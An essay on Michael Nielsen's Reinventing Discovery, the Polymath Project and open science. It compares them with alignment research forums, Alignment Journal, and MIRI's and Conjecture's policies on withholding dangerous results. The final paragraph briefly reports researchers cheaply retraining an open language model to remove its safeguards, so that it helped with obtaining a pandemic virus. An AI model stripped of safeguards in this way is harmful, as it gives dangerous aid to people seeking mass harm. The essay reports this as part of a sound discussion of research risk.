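# Michael Nielsen's Reinventing Discovery and open science as a model for AI alignment research

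## What Nielsen's book argues

Michael Nielsen is a theoretical physicist. He told the librarian John Dupuis, in *Reinventing Scientific Discovery*, that he worked on quantum computing for about thirteen years and left a tenured post in 2007 to work full time on open science. His book *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) is about what the internet could do for research of every kind. Nielsen hoped to see what he called networked science, in which many contributors work together through online tools and share their problems, ideas and data openly. He expected it to bring the most dramatic change in science in more than three hundred years, but only if scientists became much more willing to share.

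Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend and avoid harmful goals. Alignment researchers disagree about how openly to work. Many post unfinished ideas on two public web forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which is close to what Nielsen wanted all scientists to do. Others keep some results private, because a finding that helps one group make AI safer may help another with capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful but not necessarily safer. Nielsen's book is relevant to this dispute because he gives reasons why openness should speed up research and names conditions under which it would, which can be checked for any field.

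### The right person at the right time

Nielsen starts with how often scientists get stuck on side questions that somebody else could settle quickly. Nielsen (2009), in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, called this the "annoying little conjecture" problem. Proving or refuting such a conjecture may take days or weeks, while the right colleague could do it in minutes or hours, but finding that colleague is often as much work as solving the problem. On this account, much of experts' scarce attention goes to questions that suit someone else better.

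His remedy is designed serendipity, which means arranging a collaboration so that a problem often reaches the person who happens to know how to solve it. *The dream of open science* (Durrani, 2012) retells the book's imagined example. A physicist in California starts the day with ten requests for help, which software has picked out of millions. One comes from a materials scientist in Hungary who cannot work out how particles diffuse on a particular lattice. The physicist knows the subject thoroughly and replies with the outline of a solution, saving the materials scientist weeks of work.

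No such service existed, so Nielsen looked at the online projects closest to it, including Linux and Wikipedia. Gilding (2012) summarizes Nielsen's findings in *A networker's manifesto for open research*. Successful projects split the task into pieces that people can work on more or less independently. They welcome very small contributions, so people can add one useful thing and leave. They also keep a shared record, an "information commons", so newcomers can start where others stopped.

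### The Polymath Project

The book's best-known example is the Polymath project, an experiment in mathematics. On 27 January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, announced on his blog that he would try to solve a research problem in public with anyone who cared to join. Open Access News' *More on the Polymath project* (2009) reports the experiment, drawing on an article by Gowers and Nielsen. Gowers wrote that links on Nielsen's blog had prompted him to go ahead. Nielsen's website hosted the project's wiki, though Nielsen contributed none of the mathematics.

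Gowers was interested in problems that do not split naturally into many subtasks. In his ground rules, which Nielsen reproduced with comments, he asked for short remarks, welcomed half-baked ideas and discouraged people from going away for two weeks and returning with something polished. Any paper would appear under a collective pseudonym, with a link to the whole discussion. Gowers thought this link also addressed the fear of theft, because the public discussion would show who posted each comment and when. A participant with a good idea would be afraid *not* to post it, in case somebody else posted it first.

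The problem he chose was the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Its simplest interesting case fits on a 3-by-3 grid, with each cell labelled by its row and column, from (1,1) to (3,3). A "combinatorial line" is the set of three cells given by a label with at least one wildcard, where all the wildcards run through 1, 2 and 3 together. The label (2,\*) gives the second row, (\*,3) gives the third column, and (\*,\*) gives the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3). The other diagonal does not count, because along it one coordinate goes up while the other goes down. That makes seven lines. One can fill at most six of the nine cells without completing a line, because every row needs a gap. Filling every cell except those on the diagonal (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) achieves six.

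Longer labels give grids in more dimensions. Polymath (2009), in *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem*, lists the largest line-free sets for the first six:

| Dimensions | Cells in the grid | Most cells one can fill without a line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 3 | 27 | 18 | 67% |
| 4 | 81 | 52 | 64% |
| 5 | 243 | 150 | 62% |
| 6 | 729 | 450 | 62% |

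The share never rises because each grid is three copies of the previous one stacked together, and the old limit applies to every copy. The theorem is the much stronger result that the share approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. For any fraction of the cells, even one in a million, nobody can fill that fraction without completing a line once the grid has enough dimensions. The same holds for grids with four, five or any other fixed number of cells to a side. According to Scientific American's *Project Polymath* (2010), Gowers compared it to a solitaire game of tic-tac-toe in which the player tries to lose but cannot if the board has enough dimensions.

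Hillel Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson had proved the theorem in 1991 using ergodic theory, an advanced set of tools from another branch of mathematics. Gowers wanted an elementary proof, at first only for grids three cells wide.

Gowers opened the discussion on 1 February with 38 observations. The first comment came seven hours later from Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, who suggested an easier variant of the problem. Jason Dyer, a high-school teacher in Arizona, commented fifteen minutes after that, and Terence Tao of UCLA, another Fields medallist, followed three minutes later. Tao soon opened a second discussion on his own blog about grids of few dimensions. On 10 March Gowers announced that he was confident of success. Over the 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 mathematical comments, totalling some 170,000 words, according to Nielsen's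 *Introduction to the Polymath Project*.

They had a proof of the full theorem, by a different route from the one Gowers had proposed. The proof works by contradiction. If a set fills some share of a very large grid and contains no line, then the grid contains a smaller one on which the set fills a noticeably larger share. Repeating this step enough times would push the share past 100 percent, which is impossible. Unlike the 1991 proof, this one gives an explicit number of dimensions that guarantees a line. The number is enormous, a tower of 2s (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) that grows taller as the share shrinks. The result has held up, and *A simple proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem* (2012) shortens the proof using the same strategy.

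### How much depended on Gowers and Tao

A participant in the project objected to Nielsen's account, in which the schoolteacher arrives just ahead of the Fields medallist. Luke Muehlhauser had quoted the passage in *Hack Away at the Edges*, a 2011 LessWrong post, to show that progress comes from dozens of people chipping at a problem. The participant replied in the comments that what mostly kept Polymath going was the "fame and communal pull" of Gowers and Tao. Tao worked in the same field as Gowers, the participant argued, so he had not come out of nowhere. Dyer was an unrepresentative choice because most of the named contributors had advanced training, and Gowers had written more of the numbered comments than anyone else. When another reader asked whether the two men's mathematical talent had been critical, the participant said yes.

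Other readers disagreed. One granted that most of the chance of success came from Gowers and Tao, but doubted that they had made most of the discoveries, and thought their role was to get a crowd of people working at the edges. Another compared the project to a stock exchange, where traders go where other traders go, so something has to tip the balance towards one place at the start. Gowers and Tao's prestige may have been that "symmetry-breaker", signalling that Gowers's blog was where people should gather.

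Gowers had expected dozens of contributors but got "a handful, all of whom I knew personally" (quoted in Nielsen 2009, *The Polymath project*). Nielsen counted 23 people with notable contributions in the project's timeline, while Scientific American reported that six professional mathematicians did most of the work. These counts are consistent if we measure volume and usefulness separately, as Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) did in *The polymath project*. They found in the project's data that a small percentage of users created most of the content, but almost every user contributed something highly influential. They also found that leadership played an important role.

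Nielsen had seen the same uneven participation in open-source software before Polymath began. The most common contribution there changes a single line of code, but large contributions account for most of the code. So the objection refutes any claim that the crowd replaces the experts. It is weaker against designed serendipity, which requires only that someone make the useful remark, and that can happen even when contributions are uneven.

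Polymath was weakest at dividing the labour. Gowers concluded that even a small contribution required understanding the whole problem. Nielsen added that the effort of following a conversation grows with the number of people in it, and guessed that Polymath was near the point where participants spend all their time keeping up. Programmers avoid this because a newcomer can read the current code without its history, or pick one small fault from a public list and fix it, but mathematicians had no equivalent.

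Later Polymath projects had mixed results, as Nielsen acknowledged in 2011, though he judged the record very successful overall. Amateurs, including a teacher and a priest, began to help in ways that Gowers called "genuinely useful". But a commenter on *Hack Away at the Edges* observed that later projects struggled to finish without a particularly strong or famous mathematician at the centre. Tao had similarly written in the polymath blog's *General discussion* by August 2009 that "engaged leadership is quite important". He also found it hard to predict which problems people would find interesting and be able to work on. In the same thread, an outsider complained in 2012 that his proposal had attracted no comments while Tao's latest had 19, and asked whether fame was the reason. It may have been, but he later admitted that most of his projects required people to read his book first.

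### Chess, and agreement about what counts as progress

Nielsen's other main example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played an online "World Team" of some 50,000 people from 75 countries, who chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and called it the greatest game in the history of chess. In a review of *Reinventing Discovery*, Vogt (2012) recounts that the World Team's tenth move became famous, and that the disadvantage that lost it the game came from move 51, which it chose after someone had compromised Microsoft's voting system.

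Nielsen attributes the team's strength to what he calls microexpertise. Chess has so many variations that a player far below Kasparov overall may match or beat him in one narrow type of position, and with enough players, somebody usually knew the position on the board. *Update on the polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) describes how the chess player Irina Krush collected this knowledge for much of the game in a public tree of analysis, which held much of the team's best current thinking and let people who joined late catch up. Her role fits Nielsen's claim, made in January 2009, that every successful project of this type has someone at its centre who spends a great deal of time building and looking after the community.

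Nielsen attributes these groups' success to shared praxis, his term for common methods and standards that let a group agree on whether a contribution is correct or useful. He concedes that ordinary groups, such as committees, often do badly because they tend to dwell on what everyone already knows and to listen to high-status members. But a mathematician who posts a valid lemma does not need high status, because others can check it. In an interview with Lindsey Gilbert of the *Boston Review*, he contrasted this with a debate about lowering the drinking age, which splinters because the participants bring different values as well as different facts and cannot agree on when the discussion has moved forward. On Gilding's reading of the book, fine arts, politics and most of economics also lack a shared praxis.

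The need for a shared praxis restricts Nielsen's thesis more than any other condition. Without one, adding people adds opinions, and nobody can tell which to keep. Nielsen also told Dupuis that networks help when the bottleneck in research is conceptual or in data analysis, but only a little when it is building an apparatus or taking samples.

### Why scientists do not share

Scientists had mostly not seized these gains, which is surprising if the gains are so large. In a talk on *Reinventing Discovery* (2011) at the Carnegie Council, Nielsen told the story of Qwiki, a research-level encyclopedia of quantum computing that John Stockton, a graduate student at Caltech, started in 2005. Many of Nielsen's colleagues thought it was a splendid idea, but when he asked what they planned to write for it, they said they had no time and hoped others would contribute. Most of Qwiki's eventual contributors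 were spammers. Dozens of similar wikis failed, as did social networks for scientists on which organisations had spent millions of dollars.

Nielsen blames the way scientists get jobs. A young researcher with perhaps 200 hours to spare in a year can write two mediocre papers that nobody will read or a series of brilliant entries for Qwiki, but hiring committees count the papers. Polymath also fits this system, because its participants agreed at the start to publish papers in the usual way. Nielsen called it "an unconventional means to a very conventional end".

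This makes sharing a collective action problem. All scientists would be better off if everyone shared their data and ideas early, but a scientist who does so alone gives up time and credit for little in return, so urging scientists to share has little effect.

The book's model solution is the agreement on sharing human genome data. In 1996 leading figures in the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda with representatives of the agencies that funded them. They were all willing to release their data, but only if the others did too. They agreed to upload new sequence data to GenBank, a public database, within 24 hours and to place it in the public domain. Within a year the agencies had made this a condition of their grants for work on the human genome. Nielsen argues that funding encouraged disclosure in the same way in the seventeenth century. Galileo announced his first sight of Saturn's rings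 as an anagram, which secured his claim to the discovery without revealing it to his rivals. But he had already published his discovery of Jupiter's moons within about six weeks, because he wanted the Medici family as patrons and had named the moons after them.

The Bermuda agreement is a convincing example, but its circumstances made sharing easier to enforce. A few agencies controlled the money, the data were uniform, and anyone could check whether a laboratory had uploaded its sequences. Sharing half-formed ideas is harder to enforce. Even with data, few scientists had followed the example by 2011. When Nielsen asked audiences of scientists who systematically shared their data, four or five in a hundred raised a hand.

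Reviewers tended to admire the book but doubt its programme. Durrani asked what exactly scientists should do next. Vogt warned that large collectives make it harder to assess, and so to reward, individual scientists. Most pointedly, Gilding argued that Nielsen's plan depends on redesigning institutions, and that the study of institutions has no shared practice. An openly hostile piece in The Scholarly Kitchen (2011) complained that "open science" was poorly defined and pointed to Google, which had closed its public Google Labs while running a research laboratory so secret that many employees did not know of it.

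### The exceptions Nielsen allowed

Nielsen argued that publicly funded science should be open science, with some exceptions. At the Carnegie Council he exempted confidential and proprietary knowledge. In Zócalo Public Square's *Democratizing Discovery* he accepted patient privacy and "other ethical or legal reasons" as grounds for keeping data secret, and said he had no problem with companies doing applied research in secret. In NPR's *Can Science Be Done Without Secrecy?* (2012), he conceded that openness lets in bad information along with good, and cited a blogger who had spread a false rumour that physicists had found the Higgs boson.

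Nielsen came closest to discussing security when he answered a question about military secrets at the Carnegie Council. He said that classified research would stay classified, but that secrecy has drawbacks even for armies. The US military was funding much of the world's work on quantum computers because they could break certain codes, yet it left most of that work open, and some of it abroad, because that was where the best experts were. Nielsen did not discuss knowledge that is dangerous to spread in any of these talks and interviews, but he did in his later writing on AI risk.

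## The case for open forums in alignment research

The clearest documented link between Nielsen's book and alignment research is Luke Muehlhauser's December 2011 LessWrong post, *Hack Away at the Edges*. Muehlhauser worked at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He quoted the book's account of Polymath at length and applied its lesson to Friendly AI, as people then called the alignment problem. He doubted that smart people thinking in silence would solve it. If anyone did, it would be "dozens or hundreds of people" working on the tractable edges of subproblems, drawing on each other's knowledge and doing a lot of boring work. He said he had made this forecast before, so he was probably using the book to illustrate a view he already held.

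Some readers rejected the view itself. One replied that most people cannot contribute usefully to really hard problems, except by relieving those who can of mundane work. They also warned that throwing people and money at a problem that seems impossible may turn a field into "a vast heap of nonsense". Another reader thought this attitude did more damage than the wasted effort would, because it discouraged people who could have helped.

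The comments also contain some evidence about how volunteers behave. Someone who dealt with the institute's volunteers wrote that 200 people had offered to help, many saying they would do anything. The most valuable job was getting the institute's website to rank higher in search results. He had asked more than 100 people to help with it, and none was doing it. He blamed a disdain for mundane work, but a reader who had followed his link said the job looked confusing and seemed to need skills they lacked. LessWrong later had the same difficulty with research questions.

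Muehlhauser's phrase appeared again in November 2018 in *Upcoming*, the LessWrong team's announcement of a question-and-answer feature called Open Questions. The team wrote that progress on a murky question might look like breaking it into small chunks and "hacking away at the edges". The announcement links to Muehlhauser's post, so there is a connection between Nielsen and the LessWrong feature, but it is weak. The team compared the feature to Quora, Stack Exchange and MathOverflow, a site where mathematicians answer each other's research questions, but did not mention Polymath.

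LessWrong's members also had their own ideas about how groups make progress. The site's *Intellectual Progress (Society-Level)* index lists over a hundred posts on the subject, including "Why Academic Papers Are A Terrible Discussion Forum" (2012) and "United We Align" (2023), which is about using collective human intelligence for alignment. So an idea on the forums that resembles one of Nielsen's may not have come from him.

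### How the Alignment Forum works

LessWrong's developers opened a test version of the Alignment Forum on 10 July 2018 and launched it on 29 October, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. It replaced a smaller site that MIRI had run for highly technical discussion. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka, wrote that most sciences have to balance specialists' need to talk to people who already know the background with newcomers' need for somewhere to learn and prove themselves.

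The developers responded by running two connected sites. Between 50 and 100 invited researchers could post and comment on the Alignment Forum. They came from MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and elsewhere. Everything they wrote there also appeared automatically on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could reply. Those replies stayed on LessWrong unless an Alignment Forum member promoted them. Members could also promote outsiders' posts.

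Promotion also let an outsider vote on the Alignment Forum and earn karma, a reputation score based on other users' votes. The forum keeps this score separate from LessWrong's so that it reflects alignment researchers' opinions more closely. If members often promoted an outsider's work and voted for it, the system would recommend that person to the moderators as a possible member.

The founders wanted a single place for the whole field because they thought solving alignment would take a large number of researchers from many organisations, with very different approaches. They said that two decades earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference. A forum could offer much faster and more comprehensive peer review, and they hoped it would help the field form good standards and methods.

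LessWrong's team gave further arguments for open forums when it explained Open Questions. A public forum lets capable people contribute even if research organisations don't have room to hire them or they cannot move to where the jobs are. Much valuable research sat in private Google Docs, where few people could build on it and it would probably not survive. Outsiders also struggled to find out which problems researchers considered most important. The hiring argument seems the strongest because, as Nielsen argues in his case for designed serendipity, an organisation that works in private cannot know which strangers would have helped.

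### Compared with Nielsen's prescriptions

The forum closely resembles what Nielsen proposed, although its founders did not cite him when they launched it. Their rule of thumb was that any thought worth raising with a lab colleague was worth posting, much as Gowers had asked for half-baked ideas. The archive is a shared record for latecomers. Karma gives people some credit for work that never becomes a paper, although it is worth little to a university hiring committee.

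Researchers wanted this kind of informal material. Thirty-four of the invited researchers returned a survey in which they rated, from 1 to 5, how often they would like to see various kinds of post. New theoretical research averaged 4.4, and informal discussion of methods and background assumptions averaged 4.1.

The forum is less open than Polymath was. Anyone could comment on Gowers's blog, whereas an outsider's remark reaches the Alignment Forum only if a member promotes it. During the test period, one LessWrong user complained that the new site made differences in status more explicit, and asked the developers at least to hide them. The filter limits how much the experts have to read, which had become a burden in Polymath, but it also means that an unknown person with the right idea must first get a member's attention on LessWrong. The experts had no great objection to mixing with the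 public, and only one survey respondent expected to contribute less because of the link with LessWrong.

A deeper difference is that mathematicians had the common standards of a shared praxis before Polymath began, whereas the Alignment Forum's founders hoped the discussion itself would help produce them.

### The Open Questions experiment

Open Questions was a more direct test of designed serendipity. Users could post anything from a beginner's question to an open problem in alignment, and others could write detailed answers. Most writers chose topics out of their own curiosity, and the team wanted them to see what other people wanted to know. It also wanted to turn LessWrong from a place where clever people chat into one where they solve problems, and eventually to host whole research agendas. In the comments on *Upcoming*, a member of the team pointed out that famous open problems, such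 as the nature of dark matter, have often helped organize a science. The team also considered letting users attach cash prizes to questions.

One reader proposed that users split large questions into trees of smaller ones, and illustrated this with the arithmetic problem (2+3)×(4+5)+6×7. One person notes that 2+3 is 5 and asks what 4+5 and 6×7 are. Others reply with 9 and 42, someone else multiplies 5 by 9 to get 45, and only 45+42 remains. Another user can split the same problem differently, and people can work on either version. The example works because each piece makes sense by itself, so someone can answer "4+5" without knowing where it came from.

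Research questions rarely split so cleanly into separate parts. Another reader warned the team that finding problems suitable for interested strangers would be much harder than paying them. The team had modest hopes for hard questions anyway. One member guessed that nudges and incentives might get one to four more people working on them over five years.

The warning proved correct. A member of the LessWrong team later wrote that the feature had not met the team's highest hopes, because full-time researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and similar places were not handing parts of their work to outsiders by posting questions that volunteers then spent days or months answering. The team member thought one of the biggest reasons was the effort of conveying context, which came up repeatedly in interviews with researchers. Someone who hands over a question has to explain why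 it is interesting, what kind of answer would be useful and how to look for one. This means describing a large part of a current project at best, and at worst the volunteer has to study for months or years first.

This is one insider's account, without figures, but the author had every reason to want the feature to succeed. It also agrees with Gowers's finding in Polymath that even a small contribution required understanding the whole problem. Nielsen's imaginary physicist could help a stranger in Hungary because both already understood what the question meant and what would count as an answer. The LessWrong team member thought most alignment research had not reached that stage, and noted that its competing schools could not even agree on a name for the field.

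The team member's proposed replacement relied much less on a crowd. A very few people would commit to a "research agenda", meaning a set of questions and a method for answering them, and would spend the hours needed to explain or learn the background. Others might join once they had read enough. People still used the question format for lighter purposes. In March 2025, for instance, a user asked when AI could start automating alignment research and got 21 comments, according to LessWrong's index.

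So the experiment counts against designed serendipity, at least in alignment research. But it provides little evidence about whether researchers benefit from reading and criticizing each other's work in public, which was the Alignment Forum's main purpose.

### The forums in 2026

Much of the discussion is now quick and informal. *evhub's Shortform* (2022), a page of short remarks by one alignment researcher, had 324 comments by November 2026, many of them from other researchers in the field. However, one user's impression, posted as a complaint in *Q Home's Shortform* (2022) in autumn 2026, was that too few people discuss alignment ideas that go beyond today's machine-learning methods. The user suggested that LessWrong pay people to discuss them.

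The forums have also lost a useful guide, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, which summarized new research and commented on it. An attempt to revive it did not last. Irina Krush did work similar to Shah's for the World Team in its game against Kasparov.

AI has made posts much easier to produce. After LessWrong began to receive more posts and comments that looked machine-written, it adopted a policy that allows AI as an assistant but requires users to add significant value and vouch for everything in the result. An open forum depends on readers having time to sort good contributions from bad ones, and this policy puts some of that work back on the writer.

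### A journal for alignment

In early 2026 a group of researchers announced that they would found a journal, the kind of institution the Alignment Forum's founders had passed over. Their first post, *An Alignment Journal Coming Soon*, conceded that forums and preprint servers are fast, but argued that they do not certify quality or carry much weight with institutions, and that trends and hype can draw reviewers' attention to the wrong work. In a later post, the journal's founders added that forum feedback is extremely uneven. Very popular work may get deep scrutiny, but most of the rest gets no thorough expert review, and the experts who do review it usually earn no reward.

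Some in the field saw no problem, arguing that alignment researchers are already good at sending drafts to their peers. A supporter of a journal replied that criticism from people who think differently is uncomfortable to receive and takes a lot of work to give, so researchers probably get too little of it. Authors are unlikely to get such criticism from peers they pick themselves.

Alignment Journal's main remedy is to pay its reviewers. It set out a tentative scale of $100 plus $20 a page, with double pay for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finished ahead of a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. The founders had tried a simpler scheme at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. The first reports came in promptly, but reviewers were then slower to answer authors. The founders could not tell how much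 of the early speed was due to the conference's deadlines.

One reviewer of each accepted paper also writes a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses. For a decision theory paper at ODYSSEY, reviewer Daniel Herrmann explained what the author had proved, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions, and said readers who wanted new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". A summary like this is more useful to an outsider than a karma score, which shows that people liked a post but not why.

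On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. The journal borrows a good deal from the forums. Authors must post a public preprint, and anyone can volunteer to review a paper, though the editors decide whom to accept. In October the journal's website listed four papers under review, which had three of the nine reviewers they needed. However, the discussion between authors and reviewers is confidential, because the founders believe that public review makes people less honest and more combative. Readers will therefore see mainly the finished paper and the summary, whereas Polymath's readers could also see the participants' wrong turns.

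Alignment Journal will not replace the forums, because it rejects much of what they publish. It asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. It welcomes negative results, including failed attempts at a formal theory if the author can explain the failure. But it rejects most position essays without review, along with AI system tests that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance.

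The founders had promised to build the journal in the open. Dan MacKinlay, one of its two managing editors, later admitted that parts of the work had been harder to do openly than they had hoped. Recruiting a respected editorial board was sensitive, and the founders did not want to announce policies before the board had agreed to them.

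## The case for withholding alignment research

Some alignment researchers object to publishing by default because a correct and useful result may do harm once it is public. This objection is more serious than the forums' difficulties, most of which come from a shortage of time and attention.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this danger in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*. An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Better checking can help limit the damage from false rumours and bad science, but it doesn't make a true result safer.

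Arguments about alignment research often fail to distinguish three worries. The simplest is that a result could help someone cause harm directly. Bostrom's examples include the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon, though he noted that a general idea can be dangerous even without the details.

A result could also speed up capabilities research, even if nobody means any harm. A company might use a new theory of how learning systems pursue goals to build a more powerful system before anyone knows how to make it safe.

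Public discussion could also do harm by drawing attention to dangerous ideas, even if every fact in it was already public. Someone who wants to do damage has too many options to investigate, and the discussion can show them which are promising. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts at suppression can backfire, because people infer that a secret must be valuable.

These worries require different precautions. Leaving out a few steps may be enough to make a recipe for a weapon unusable, but it does not help if the general idea itself would speed up capabilities research, which was MIRI's main concern.

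### MIRI's reasons

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, explained the policy in a post. He said he was describing his own reasoning, not giving an argument that would lead any rational person in his position to the same decision.

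The policy suited MIRI's research, which Soares called "deconfusion", meaning making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. His example was his own confusion at age ten about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides. By twenty he had learned the concepts mathematicians had worked out, and he was no longer confused. MIRI hoped to clear up similar confusion about ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" an AI system at a task, which Soares admitted he still struggled to explain without talking nonsense.

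Soares argued that research like MIRI's is of little use to outsiders in its early stages. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notes and wait for the equations. Soares thought that MIRI's work was still at the notebook stage and that writing it up took time away from research. He often met people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood the reasons for them. He also knew of no venue in AI for a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused than before.

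He next claimed that it is very hard to predict which insights will help capabilities, and he explained this with two pieces of mathematics. One is interval arithmetic, in which a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. If a quantity lies between 4 and 9, for example, its square root lies between 2 and 3. The method ensures that the error in a calculation is no larger than the user assumes, but it does not make the calculation faster. If a theory of alignment were like this, MIRI should spread it as widely as possible, since it would make AI safer without making it more powerful.

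The other is probability theory. It isn't enough by itself to pick out pictures of cats, and a programmer can build a system that does so without thinking much about probability. But probability and statistics were central to the discovery of machine learning, and researchers still think about their algorithms in those terms. If a theory of alignment is like this, publishing it could lead to advances in capabilities years later. Soares considered both outcomes plausible and saw no reliable way to know in advance which would happen, so he favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

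He conceded that this danger is smaller if powerful AI is close, because a new theory would have little time to affect how people build it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if time was short.

The most unusual argument for withholding research is that publishing can inhibit researchers' own thinking. Many at MIRI, including Soares, found that they flinched away from new ideas before considering how those ideas might advance capabilities. MIRI then tried closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating approval process. People reported that they thought more freely and brainstormed more widely, since they could wait until after they had an idea to worry about its effects.

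The evidence for this is weak. It consists of impressions from a small group who already shared the worry, and nobody measured whether the retreats produced better research. Still, these impressions describe a drawback of openness that is easy to miss, because nobody can see which ideas it prevented.

Soares also argued that small or isolated groups have often made the early advances in a science. They can develop a new way of looking at a problem without constantly explaining it in everyone else's terms. He compared them to start-up founders who work in secret and find this helps them focus, but he did not consider better focus a major reason on its own to withhold research.

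### What MIRI expected to lose

MIRI expected its policy of withholding research to have drawbacks. Attracting and judging new researchers would be harder because fewer people would get a chance to work with the institute. Researchers elsewhere would miss insights that might have sped up their work, and MIRI would get less feedback from them. Donors would have less evidence about whether the institute deserved their money. Keeping secrets would also cause social problems and add administrative work.

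MIRI planned to work hard on the recruitment problem and was not very worried about slowing outsiders down, but it expected to face the policy's other drawbacks more or less in full. They were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018 money was less of a constraint, and MIRI had come to think other organisations could do outreach better. Soares expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall, though by the end of 2020 MIRI had concluded that the new research had largely failed.

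The policy allowed MIRI to make exceptions by publishing a finding, or by sharing it only with other closed safety groups or with people it trusted to be careful. Waiting kept these options open, but Soares acknowledged that it also gave others less time to build on a result and made them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

### How this conflicts with Nielsen's book

Much of MIRI's case is compatible with *Reinventing Discovery*. On capabilities, MIRI agrees that openness speeds up research but argues that this can be harmful when it helps the wrong projects. Its claim about self-censorship applies only in fields where researchers are afraid of what their ideas may do, and the participants in Polymath had no reason to fear a theorem about grids.

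Nielsen argues that large groups can collaborate well only if they share a praxis, meaning a common body of knowledge and techniques. This condition covers the difficulty of communicating early ideas. MIRI did not share a praxis with most AI researchers, so by Nielsen's account it could expect less help from a crowd.

Only the claim about isolation directly contradicts the book, because designed serendipity depends on taking problems to strangers early. Soares's own example supports Nielsen. Maxwell found his equations by reading Faraday's work, but he was born in 1831, the year Faraday discovered electromagnetic induction, so Faraday could hardly have picked him as a trusted colleague at the time. Most scientists may not need the notebooks, but someone the author has never met might.

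MIRI's case doesn't need that claim, since it depends mainly on how hard it is to predict an idea's consequences. But that difficulty also makes it hard to predict which insights an outsider would need to make AI safe. To favour secrecy, one also has to believe that publishing an insight that helps capabilities is worse than withholding one that helps safety.

The best reason to withhold alignment research is that publication is hard to undo, while MIRI can still release a withheld result later. In a 2021 entry in *Sporadica* (2024), his online collection of short notes, Nielsen wrote that the printing press, journals and new norms of credit had made discovery almost irreversible for the first time. He was describing a great achievement of the scientific revolution, but the same irreversibility gives someone with a dangerous idea a reason to wait before publishing it.

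### Later policies

Conjecture, a London alignment company, published its internal infohazard policy in July 2022. The policy mainly addressed ideas that could speed up capabilities, and it sorted information into secret, private and public. Only named individuals could know a secret, while private information could go to a wider group, such as the whole company. This is more flexible than a single default, but somebody still has to judge how dangerous each project is. If MIRI was right, that judgment is hardest at the start of a project, when the decision matters most.

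In 2023 the debate shifted to interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. Soares still supported it, but he urged researchers to keep it closed if they came to understand AI systems well enough to advance capabilities significantly. In the LessWrong post *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan argued that no general rule would work, because projects differ in how much they help alignment and capabilities. They suggested showing the riskier work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. This reverses MIRI's default for ordinary results, but assumes that researchers can usually tell which work is risky.

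### Nielsen on dangerous knowledge

Nielsen took part in OpenAI's founding meeting in 2015, but then stopped working on neural networks and declined further involvement. Starting in 2023, he published a series of essays on existential risk, meaning threats that could kill everyone. They are mostly about artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that could quickly learn to do nearly all intellectual work far better than people. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he wrote that he had spent much of his career on how to speed up science, and now wondered if he had been "playing on the wrong team".

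Nielsen argues that deep understanding of the world is inherently dual-use, helping both beneficial and harmful projects. Quantum mechanics contributed to modern medicine, materials and electronics, but also to nuclear weapons, and he does not see how anyone could have had those benefits without the weapons. *Which Future?* (2026) applies the argument to biology. Gene therapy needs viruses that can infect people and evade their immune systems. Researchers who learn to control these properties to heal people can often use the same control to make a virus more dangerous.

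The extreme case is what Nielsen calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple set of instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He asks readers to imagine asking an all-knowing oracle whether a bright teenager with $10,000 and a spare month could build a device that destroys the world. Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people will probably find one eventually if science continues under its present institutions, and that ASI would make this happen much sooner.

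He cannot prove this, and he has noticed that people's views depend heavily on their training. Many of the imaginative scientists he has asked find such recipes plausible, perhaps because they know how unlikely fire or a nuclear chain reaction would have sounded before anyone had seen one. He suspects many economists are less worried because they have little feeling for how much power is hidden in the physical world, but neither group's intuition is strong evidence.

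These views lead him to judge alignment research harshly. He argues that alignment techniques make AI systems more attractive to customers, governments and investors, which pays for more powerful systems. How far this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, his main example, is disputed. He also thinks the safeguards will not last, and cites work in which Kevin Esvelt's group spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model, making it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

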